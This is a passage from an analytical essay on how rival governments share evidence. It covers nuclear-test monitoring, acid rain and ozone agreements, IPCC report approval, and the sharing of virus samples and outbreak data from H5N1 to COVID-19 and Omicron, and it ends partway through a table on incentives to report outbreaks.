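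Negotiators built on the third trial when they wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Countries that sign it can receive the raw data from its International Monitoring System and analysis from a data centre in Vienna. The system has 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send it on request. Other stations detect sound in the air and the sea or collect radioactive particles. Host countries generally run the stations, but the equipment adds digital signatures to the data so that others can detect tampering, which largely resolves the Western worry of 1958 about switched wires.

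The treaty also settled the old argument about who interprets the evidence. The data centre describes an event without accusing anyone, and each government draws its own conclusion. A government that suspects a violation can request an inspection, which needs 30 votes from the 51-member executive council. No country has a veto, and seismic readings do not trigger inspections automatically.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. On 17 February 2026 it had 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs the treaty's monitoring network. The treaty must be ratified by all 44 listed countries to enter into force, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The network is already operating, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities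 certified, but the organisation cannot carry out inspections until the treaty is in force.

### What happened on 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he also said China had muffled such explosions by decoupling and was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before making the accusation.

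On the day of the accusation, Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later, he said it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute, compares the two statements. They are compatible because the network can detect events that are too small for it to identify. It can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller.

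The shared data settled several things. A network station in Kazakhstan recorded the signal (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026), so the evidence did not come only from American intelligence. American officials and the CTBTO agree that something happened at 9:18 GMT. According to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a US official put its magnitude at 2.75, compared with 4.9 to 6.5 for China's tests in the 1990s. An unmuffled test of 500 tons or more is therefore very unlikely.

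The cause of the signal is still unresolved. With the Semipalatinsk constants, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about five tons. This estimate is rough because the formula was derived from much larger explosions at a different test site. Liang reports that decoupling in hard rock might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The signal could therefore have come from a muffled test of about 100 to 200 tons, which would fit the American claim, but it could also have come from a small unmuffled explosion or an earthquake.

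Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, was much more certain, seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found that the seismic waves could fit an explosion, but that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station is available. It could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite images, though a hidden test might leave none.

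The second event doesn't settle the matter either. An explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two jolts, but so can earthquakes, as Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* notes. The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart. If accurate, they would rule out a collapse of the first event's cavity, but locations for such weak signals may be off by tens of kilometres.

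Because the recordings are shared, outside scientists can reanalyse them. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched three days of the network's data for faint signals that resembled known events. He found 30, mostly in places with a history of natural or industrial activity, and 20 of them fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining. His software produced the list, and analysts would still need to review it. The work shows how much background activity could mask a small test, but it doesn't identify the disputed event.

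An inspection soon after the event might have found radioactive gas or a fresh cavity. Neither the United States nor China can demand one under a treaty that neither has ratified. They have instead discussed the matter in private. The talks cover new verification methods, and China has denied the charge there too, according to Говорит Москва's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that by October the United States was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

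The United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the blast, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled nuclear test. The experiment will help American analysts, but it took place in American rock, and China has little reason to accept conclusions drawn only by Americans. A chemical explosion of known size at Lop Nur, China's test site, measured with instruments from both countries, would be more useful to both.

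Cooperation on nuclear test monitoring needs scientists who can safely visit each other's countries. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, has been detained in China since November 2024 on spying charges, according to *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026). A US senator says the detention is wrongful. Whether or not the charges are true, the detention gives other American seismologists a reason not to visit China.

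## Ozone, acid rain and climate science

Nuclear test monitoring shows that rival governments can come to trust the same instruments. Governments also organised shared science on acid rain, ozone loss and climate change, and the widely different results give some idea of what such trust can achieve. European emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, fell by 46% between 1980 and 1993. Production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that have most damaged the ozone layer, almost stopped. But emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first assessment.

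### Acid rain across the Iron Curtain

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in clouds. In 1968 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén reported that Scandinavian rain was becoming more acid every year, and attributed this to sulphur from distant sources. If he was right, other countries' power stations were killing fish in Swedish lakes, and those countries would want evidence that didn't come only from Sweden. Eleven Western European countries began a joint study in 1972. They listed their emissions, measured air and rain at ground stations, and used weather data to calculate where the sulphur went. According to *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* (di Primio, 1996), they found that all the European countries were exchanging pollution on a large scale.

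The communist countries had not taken part. In 1975 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who wanted to keep East–West talks going, proposed all-European conferences on the environment, energy and transport. Western governments took up the environmental proposal, and on 13 November 1979 both blocs adopted the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. It set no limits on emissions, but its members promised to exchange information and, "as far as possible", to reduce pollution gradually.

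The convention took over a monitoring programme called EMEP, which had started two years earlier. Each country estimates its emissions, mostly by multiplying the fuel it burns by the sulphur that a tonne of that fuel releases. National laboratories measure sulphur in air and rain, and a centre in Norway checks their work. Two modelling centres, one in Oslo and one in Moscow, calculate how the wind carries the emissions and where they land, then compare the results with the measurements. They produce a table of how much of each country's sulphur falls on every other country. The Moscow centre allowed Soviet scientists to do the calculations themselves instead of taking them from a NATO member.

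A detailed map of Soviet emissions would have shown where the country's factories and power stations were and how hard they were running, which the Soviet government treated as secret. The convention let members report either their emissions from each square of a grid or the amount of pollution crossing their borders. The Soviet Union could therefore keep its secret by reporting the border figures, which were the ones that mattered most to its neighbours. A 1985 protocol offered the same choice, requiring members to cut sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993, so the Soviet Union could comply by reducing only the pollution that blew westwards. The Soviet government also had something to gain, because Europe's prevailing wind is from the south-west and brought it more pollution than it sent out.

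Only half of the 1985 protocol's 20 European members reported their sulphur emissions for every year from 1980 to 1993. Many also revised their figures for 1980, the baseline for the 30% cut, and the Eastern European figures changed most. Estimates were uncertain by at least 10%, and Di Primio points out that nobody could verify the estimates independently, since EMEP's centres were national laboratories with no power to inspect. Still, rain slowly became less acid, as expected if the reported cuts were real. A government could probably have hidden a small breach, but measurements of its neighbours' rain would have revealed a very large one.

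### How RAINS turned data into targets

In the early 1990s, negotiators planned to follow the 30% cut with a uniform cut of 60%. They dropped this plan because of RAINS, a computer model that the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, had begun developing in 1983. The model combines EMEP's calculations of where pollution lands with the cost of reducing it in each country. It also uses "critical loads", the amounts of acid that particular soils and lakes can absorb each year without long-term damage. Limestone soils have higher critical loads than granite soils because they neutralise acid.

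To see why this changed the negotiations, suppose two countries each emit 100 units of sulphur. A forest receives a fifth of country A's emissions and a twentieth of country B's, for a total of 25 units, but it can tolerate only 10.

| | Now | Uniform 60% cut | Targeted cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A's emissions | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| Country B's emissions | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Sulphur reaching the forest | 25 | 10 | 10 |
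| Total emissions removed | 0 | 120 | 75 |

Both plans protect the forest, but the targeted one removes 75 units instead of 120. If every unit costs the same to remove, it is 37.5% cheaper. However, country A pays for all of it, and may consider that unfair even if it accepts every number in the table. Hordijk and Amann write in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (2007) that negotiators took a long time to accept unequal cuts for this reason. They estimate that the targeted approach saved several billion euros a year. Both led work on the model, so they may overstate its influence.

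Trust in the RAINS model of acid rain has been attributed partly to IIASA, a research institute funded by scientific organisations in both East and West. Its researchers came from many countries and went through the input data with each government separately, so a government could correct its own figures before seeing what emission cuts the model implied for it. Anyone with a few hours' training could also use the model to test a different policy.

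In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse several scenarios. In one, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical loads fell from 30% in 1990 to 7%. With small changes, this scenario became the basis of the protocol that governments signed in Oslo in June 1994. Germany had to cut its emissions to 83% below 1980 levels by 2000, and Spain to 35% below. Britain, which wanted more time, had to cut its emissions by 50% by 2000 and 80% by 2010.

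It is harder to say how much of the fall in emissions the agreements caused. Several countries had made large cuts before the 1985 protocol came into force in 1987. Britain refused to join that protocol but cut its emissions by 37% over roughly the same period. Most of Eastern Europe's reduction came after 1987, much of it because heavy industry collapsed at the end of communism. Joint research did seem to matter in Britain. Its coal and electricity industries had paid for a study by the British, Swedish and Norwegian scientific academies. In 1986, while the study was under way, the state electricity company accepted that it should fit sulphur filters to some power stations.

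### Ozone: an agreement before the proof

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift upwards, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that committed them to do research and exchange data but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring, an "ozone hole" that no model had predicted.

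Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They knew from laboratory work that chlorine destroys ozone, and from air samples that CFCs were accumulating, but they did not know what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others thought that changes in air circulation or the solar cycle could explain it. No one had convincingly shown that ozone was declining over the places where most people live. While the diplomats met, scientists were sending research aircraft into the hole from Chile. The scientists found that ozone was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was highest, but they did not announce this until two weeks after the signing.

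The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999, which would still have let chlorine accumulate. Its members also agreed to review the science, effects and technology at least every four years. They could use a two-thirds vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covered, and the new limits would bind every member without parliaments having to ratify a new treaty.

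| New evidence | Next decision |
|---|---|
| 1988–89: CFCs are the main cause of the ozone hole, and ozone is also declining over the northern hemisphere | London, 1990: industrial countries to end CFC use by 2000 |
| 1991: ozone is declining at middle latitudes in spring and summer too, when people are outdoors | Copenhagen, 1992: deadline moved forward to 1996 |

These decisions reflected both better evidence and the falling cost of ending CFC use. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, a few days after an international panel reported the northern losses, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It then stood to profit from a ban, which would force its customers to buy substitutes.

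The protocol also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them either. Poorer countries got ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to create a fund to pay the additional costs of doing so. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

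### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 the ban on making CFCs applied to every country. Old refrigerators and insulating foam still leaked CFCs, but less each year, so the amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, had instead slowed by about half after 2012.

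A rough calculation shows how scientists could infer CFC-11 emissions from its concentration in the atmosphere. The atmosphere destroys about one part in 57.5 of its CFC-11 each year. It held about 5.3 million tonnes in 2016, so it would destroy about 92,000 tonnes in a year. But the measured concentration fell by only one part per trillion, or about 23,000 tonnes, so new emissions must have replaced the other 69,000 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues' more careful estimate was 67,000 tonnes a year, compared with 54,000 in the decade to 2012. That is an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, at a time when countries were reporting almost no production.

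Changes in air circulation could have produced part of this result, perhaps as much as half. But circulation could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which suggested a new source in the north. From 2013, air reaching the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii each autumn contained more CFC-11 whenever it contained more of certain other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation because their rate would have had to double in 15 years.

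Hawaii is too far away for measurements there to identify the province the emissions came from. Researchers instead used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and ran weather models to find where the polluted air had been. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, which some of them wrote, puts the increase in emissions from eastern China at about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2017, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Nobody has traced the rest, partly because few stations can detect emissions from other regions.

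Meanwhile, a campaign group had gone to China to look. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes widespread illegal use by foam manufacturers there. China's environment ministry rejected the findings, but it also agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*

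Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated 52,000 tonnes for 2019, 18,000 less than the year before. Science News reported that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, 10,000 less than its average for 2014 to 2017. That drop was about 60% of the global fall from the 2014–2017 average, with a wide margin of error. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that emissions of related chemicals had fallen there one to two years earlier, a sign that factories in the region had been making CFC-11 as well as using it.

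Some questions remain open. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, far less than the measurements implied. Much of the new CFC-11 is probably inside foam and will leak for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate this added amount at 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

China had already banned the chemical, so the government could act against companies that were breaking Chinese law without having to admit that the foreign scientists were right. Enforcing the ban also cost the wider economy little. Because the stations were in other countries, China could not switch them off or expect a false claim of success to go unnoticed. Shared measurements would have been much less effective if Beijing had wanted to protect the offending industry.

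### Governments as editors of climate science

Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Scientists write its long reports, and governments comment on the drafts. The scientists then write a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates approve it line by line at a meeting that usually lasts about a week, and a sentence stays in only if no government maintains an objection to it. The scientists attend and can refuse any change that contradicts the full report, so delegates can delete or soften a finding but cannot reverse it. When governments set up AI assessments after 2023, they copied the IPCC's review of research but not its line-by-line approval.

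Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the summary later, since its own delegates agreed to every sentence. But delegates can also use the process to remove useful information. In April 2014 they met in Berlin to approve a summary on reducing emissions. Figures in the draft grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. Several developing countries objected. The 1992 climate convention puts the main duty to cut emissions on a fixed list of richer countries, and a new grouping might have become an argument for changing it. The delegates took out the figures, although the data stayed in the full report.

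Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that governments had deleted almost 75% of the text summarising it. He suggested renaming the document the "Summary by Policymakers". The delegates in Berlin were really arguing about who would have to pay, not how much each country emitted, and they treated the presentation of the data as part of that negotiation.

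The need for consensus has since delayed the reports themselves. In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when to publish the next set. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reports that India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the most vocal supporters of releasing the volumes on climate impacts and emission cuts after 2028, the year of a UN progress review that the reports are supposed to inform. An envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty". By 4 December, governments had settled a separate dispute over the budget but still had not agreed on the timetable, according to AFP's *Climate panel settles budget row but report deadlock persists* (2026).

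### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) gives the same reason for all 66, that membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States". The administration also said many of the bodies promoted "radical climate policies" and global governance, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed "climate orthodoxy" among his complaints and said the organisations sought to constrain American sovereignty.

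The administration did not identify any IPCC finding it considers wrong in these statements, though Trump had gone further at the UN in September 2025, when he called climate change a "con job". The official objections were about cost and sovereignty, much like those the administration raised a month later against the UN's panel on AI.

The US withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2026). The IPCC has no exit procedure, so a government leaves by ceasing to take part. The United States began to do so in March 2025, when it missed a plenary for the first time since 1988. Carbon Brief calculates in its *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal that the United States had provided about $67 million, or about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the panel. American scientists still take part, and 55 of the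 people writing the next reports work at American institutions.

Earlier American governments, Republican and Democratic, had helped to approve every IPCC summary, but those approvals did not bind the next president. EMEP was partly protected against governments changing their minds because a 1984 protocol made contributions to its budget compulsory, whereas the IPCC relies on voluntary contributions.

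### Experts or incentives?

The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that expert communities drove the ozone agreement. These are networks of specialists in several countries who share an understanding of a problem and a view of what to do about it. Such specialists worked in American agencies and at the UN's environment programme. In his account, governments did not understand the problem, so they turned to the experts, who helped define each country's interests. This fits the timing of DuPont's decision. It also fits Britain's change of position. Britain resisted deep cuts in 1987 to protect its chemical industry but called for much deeper ones a year later, after the new findings.

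The economist Scott Barrett places more weight on incentives and how a treaty changes them. He notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefit was still about $1.4 trillion if the United States made the same cuts alone. A government with payoffs like these has reason to act even if it does not trust others to do the same.

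Most countries had less to gain, and for them Barrett stresses the trade restrictions and payments. Suppose ten identical countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 4, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 4 = 6. But each country pays 4 for its own cut and gets back only 1 from it, so it does better by leaving the cuts to others, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. Now suppose the members stop trading with outsiders, and each member's boycott costs an outsider 0.5. Joining still means a net loss of 3, but once seven others have joined, staying out costs at least 3.5, so the dilemma becomes an assurance game. The example assumes that a boycott costs the members nothing, which is roughly right for CFCs but would be badly wrong for oil or steel.

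Climate change is harder to address than ozone depletion in almost every respect. A few companies made most CFCs, and substitutes were soon available, while fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required cuts only from industrial countries and had no trade restrictions to deter them from leaving. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, after domestic opposition centred on the exemption of China and India. William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer used an economic model to estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring $12 billion in benefits. Critics object that such models give too little weight to later generations and to the chance of a catastrophe. But an American government that believed estimates close to these could accept all of the IPCC's physical science and still refuse to join.

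Haas's answer is that governments controlled the IPCC too closely for its experts to have the same influence. The Berlin meeting lends this some support. But the IPCC's central message, that human emissions are warming the planet, passed line-by-line approval in stronger terms each time, and global emissions continued to rise.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs, offer a better comparison of the two explanations. They do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down through an amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Its terms included trade restrictions and money for poorer countries, and substitutes for HFCs were already on sale. The amendment was based on the same climate science as the Kyoto Protocol, which had not got through the US Senate. American chemical companies supported the amendment because they made the substitutes,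 and in 2022 the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27.

This favours Barrett, although nobody could have learned from incentives alone that HFCs were a problem. Evidence changed what governments thought they would lose by doing nothing, as it did for Britain in 1988. Whether they then made cuts depended mostly on what the cuts would cost and on what would happen to a country that stayed out of the agreement. Trump's January 2026 list does not include the Montreal Protocol, though his review of other treaties continues.

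## Virus samples and outbreak investigations

Stations in South Korea and Japan could measure the CFC-11 coming from eastern China, so the Chinese government could not keep it secret. A government has far more control over the evidence of a new virus, because the patients, samples and hospital records are all in its country until the virus spreads abroad. *Data, disease and diplomacy*, an article about a database for sharing influenza data, explains why a government might withhold this evidence. It may fear economic damage, or being seen as the country that caused a pandemic. Poorer countries also worry that they won't be able to afford the vaccines that others make from their samples.

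### Indonesia stops sending samples

Indonesia reported 116 human cases of the bird flu H5N1 between July 2005 and December 2007, more than any other country, and 81% of the patients died, according to *Viral Sovereignty* (Hong, 2018). The virus rarely passed from person to person, but scientists feared it would change and do so more often. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted samples so it could watch for such changes and prepare vaccines. For decades, countries had sent influenza samples to its laboratories free of charge.

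Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 virus samples with WHO in late 2006. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, links the decision to an Australian company's vaccine based on a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied them. Indonesia argued that poor countries were giving away viruses and then could not afford the resulting products. It withheld samples for most of 2007 and resumed only some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*.

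The US health secretary, Mike Leavitt, accused Indonesia of holding out for royalties. According to the Taipei Times (2008), an adviser to Indonesia's health minister replied that the country wanted a system that would give developing countries access to pandemic vaccines, not money for its samples.

The two sides also disagreed about the law. The United States said that the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on outbreaks, required countries to share samples without preconditions. But the regulations require countries to share "public health information", such as laboratory results and case numbers, and don't expressly require them to share samples. Indonesia relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over their genetic resources. Fidler thinks the convention is a poor fit because it is meant to help countries conserve those resources,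 and bird flu is not something they want to conserve. In May 2007 WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, reaffirmed both the regulations and countries' rights over their biological resources, which left the legal question open.

In practice the law mattered less than who had the samples, and as Fidler puts it, those who needed them had to bargain. An American and Japanese offer of $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, produce and stockpile vaccines did not end the standoff. In 2009 a pandemic caused by a different influenza virus, H1N1, revived the argument over access, as *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* describes. Rich countries had reserved most of the early vaccine through advance orders. Indonesia had been right about who would get the vaccine, but withholding samples had weakened the surveillance that protected its own people.

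### The influenza bargain of 2011

In May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic but not seasonal ones. WHO's *Influenza* (2024) describes how it works:

1. A country that finds such a virus is expected to send it promptly to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates.
2. The laboratories analyse the virus, develop strains suitable for vaccines, and share the results with governments and manufacturers.
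3. A company that receives material from the network signs a contract with WHO, promising supplies or other help for the next pandemic.
4. Manufacturers that use the network also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year, most of which pays for preparation in countries with weak health systems.

WHO's model contract requires makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs to accept at least two of six options. They can donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine, reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, make similar commitments for antivirals, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO may accept as little as 5% or ask for as much as 20%. A company that made 200 million doses and chose the first two options at 10% would donate 20 million doses and sell WHO another 20 million at affordable prices. It would have to supply them as they were produced, so poorer countries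 would not have to wait until richer ones had finished buying.

By 2026 the framework had raised $350 million, supported 86 countries and produced more than 100 contracts, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts cover about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. If factories made 4 billion doses in the first year, WHO would have access to about 440 million, enough for one dose for about one person in 19. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat* (Huvos, 2026) calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health.

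Countries have already received the money, but the vaccine promises are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. A government could also stop a factory from exporting doses, regardless of what its owner had signed. India did this with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, when its own cases surged, and the international programme that supplied poorer countries lost its main source. Another gap is that a company can now design a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence without receiving a sample. A 2019 amendment extended the contracts to some indirect uses of the samples, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022).

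### A duty to report, without inspectors

The influenza framework covers one family of viruses, while WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005), which took effect in June 2007, cover any event that might become an international health emergency. A government must notify WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Because of the last criterion, a government may have to report an outbreak partly because the report could damage its economy.

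Governments must notify WHO within 24 hours, whereas the 1986 nuclear accident convention requires notification only "forthwith". But the 24 hours begin when officials finish assessing the event, and they are allowed up to 48 hours to assess an urgent one. A government can therefore comply and still notify WHO three days after first hearing of the outbreak.

Without waiting for a notification, WHO can follow up reports from other sources, such as doctors and newspapers, and ask the government concerned to confirm them. The government must then reply within 24 hours with whatever information it has. Governments therefore gain less by staying silent, because a leak can start the process. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger, and can offer experts to support an investigation on site. If the government refuses, WHO can tell other countries what it knows, but it has no right to enter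 a hospital, market or laboratory.

### COVID-19 under these rules

WHO first heard of the outbreak in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019, when its staff found a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for confirmation the next day, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January. On 11 January a team led by the Shanghai scientist Zhang Yongzhen published the virus's genome without official permission. Other Chinese laboratories had sequenced it days earlier. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after he published, while vaccine developers around the world began using the genome.

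Seventeen international experts went to Wuhan in January 2021 to study the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 with 17 Chinese experts. Their joint report, published that March, rated infection through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The international members had asked for anonymised records of the 174 patients known to have fallen ill in December 2019. According to Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, they received only a summary. The records could have shown whom each patient had met and where they had been, and could have let outsiders check how Chinese researchers had chosen the 174.

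Each half of the team also had to accept the other's wording. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international half, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to include the laboratory hypothesis only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it. When the report came out, WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the hypothesis needed more investigation. The United States and 13 other governments complained about delays and missing data. In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected it.

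WHO then set up its own advisory group, SAGO, whose members did not need Chinese colleagues' approval for their conclusions. According to WHO, the group concluded in June 2025 that the "weight of available evidence" suggested the virus had spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. Its chair, Marietjie Venter, said a laboratory accident could be "neither confirmed nor excluded" because China had not provided the necessary data, the Saudi Gazette reported. The group was divided, and that week one member resigned and three asked for their names to be taken off the report.

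Much of the evidence that could narrow the dispute remains with governments:

| Missing evidence | Who has it | What it could help show |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients | China | How the first known infections were related |
| Details of animals sold at Wuhan's markets | China | Which species and suppliers to investigate |
| Records of work and safety at Wuhan's laboratories | China | Whether any laboratory had the virus or a close relative |
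| Intelligence reports on the origin | Several governments | What their public claims are based on |

Tedros said WHO had asked other governments for their intelligence reports but had seen neither the reports nor the data behind them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

Evidence can also arrive late. In 2023, genetic data that Chinese scientists had collected at Wuhan's Huanan market in early 2020 appeared in an international database. The data added to the evidence that animals able to catch the virus, including raccoon dogs, had been at the market, but by then nobody could test those animals. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* explains that the data did not show that any of them had infected a person.

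American agencies disagree about the origin of the virus. The FBI has favoured a laboratory-related origin since 2021, with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy came to the same view in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025, both with low confidence. As of 2023, four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural infection, also with low confidence. In April 2025 the White House published a web page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin, without these qualifications. Later that month the Chinese government issued a white paper that cited the joint study's finding that a laboratory leak was "extremely unlikely", suggested that the virus might have appeared in the United States first, and called for the next investigation to take place there.

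China's refusal to release the data is weak evidence for either explanation, because a laboratory accident and an outbreak that began with badly regulated animal sales would both be embarrassing. The refusal has still hurt China, since it cannot disprove the American accusation without the records it is withholding.

In May 2021 an independent panel appointed by WHO recommended giving the organisation power to investigate outbreaks in any country at short notice. Governments did not grant that power when they amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. The amended text says WHO "should", rather than "may", tell other countries about a serious event if the affected government refuses its help. That government can still decline an offer of on-site assessment (European Commission, *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024). The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025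 (WHO, *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*).

### What South Africa got for reporting Omicron

South Africa followed the regulations when its scientists found an unusual coronavirus variant in November 2021. The government reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it the next day. Within hours Britain said it would stop flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. Three days later the United States barred most travellers from eight countries in southern Africa, though not from Britain or Belgium, which had also found cases by then. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

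The governments that imposed the bans had a case, because nobody yet knew how dangerous Omicron was and even a short delay might have helped hospitals prepare. But Dutch officials later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, by which time Omicron was spreading widely in both countries.

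The regulations restrict travel bans. A government must base them on scientific principles and the available evidence, and they must not disrupt travel more than reasonable alternatives would. If it turns travellers away, it must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask it to reconsider, and the affected country can ask for talks, but neither can force the government to lift the ban or pay for the damage.

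Disclosure is likely to fail when the country that discloses loses from it and others benefit. Suppose a country that reports a new variant would lose 10 units through travel bans and receive 3 units of foreign help, while the early warning would be worth 50 to everyone else. Reporting would leave the world 43 units better off overall, even though the reporting country would lose 7. If the country stays silent, there is a 50% chance that someone else will find the variant and the bans will follow anyway, without the help, so its expected loss is only 5. The table shows how different provisions would change the choice.

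| Provision | Result of reporting | Expected result of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7 | −5 | Silence |
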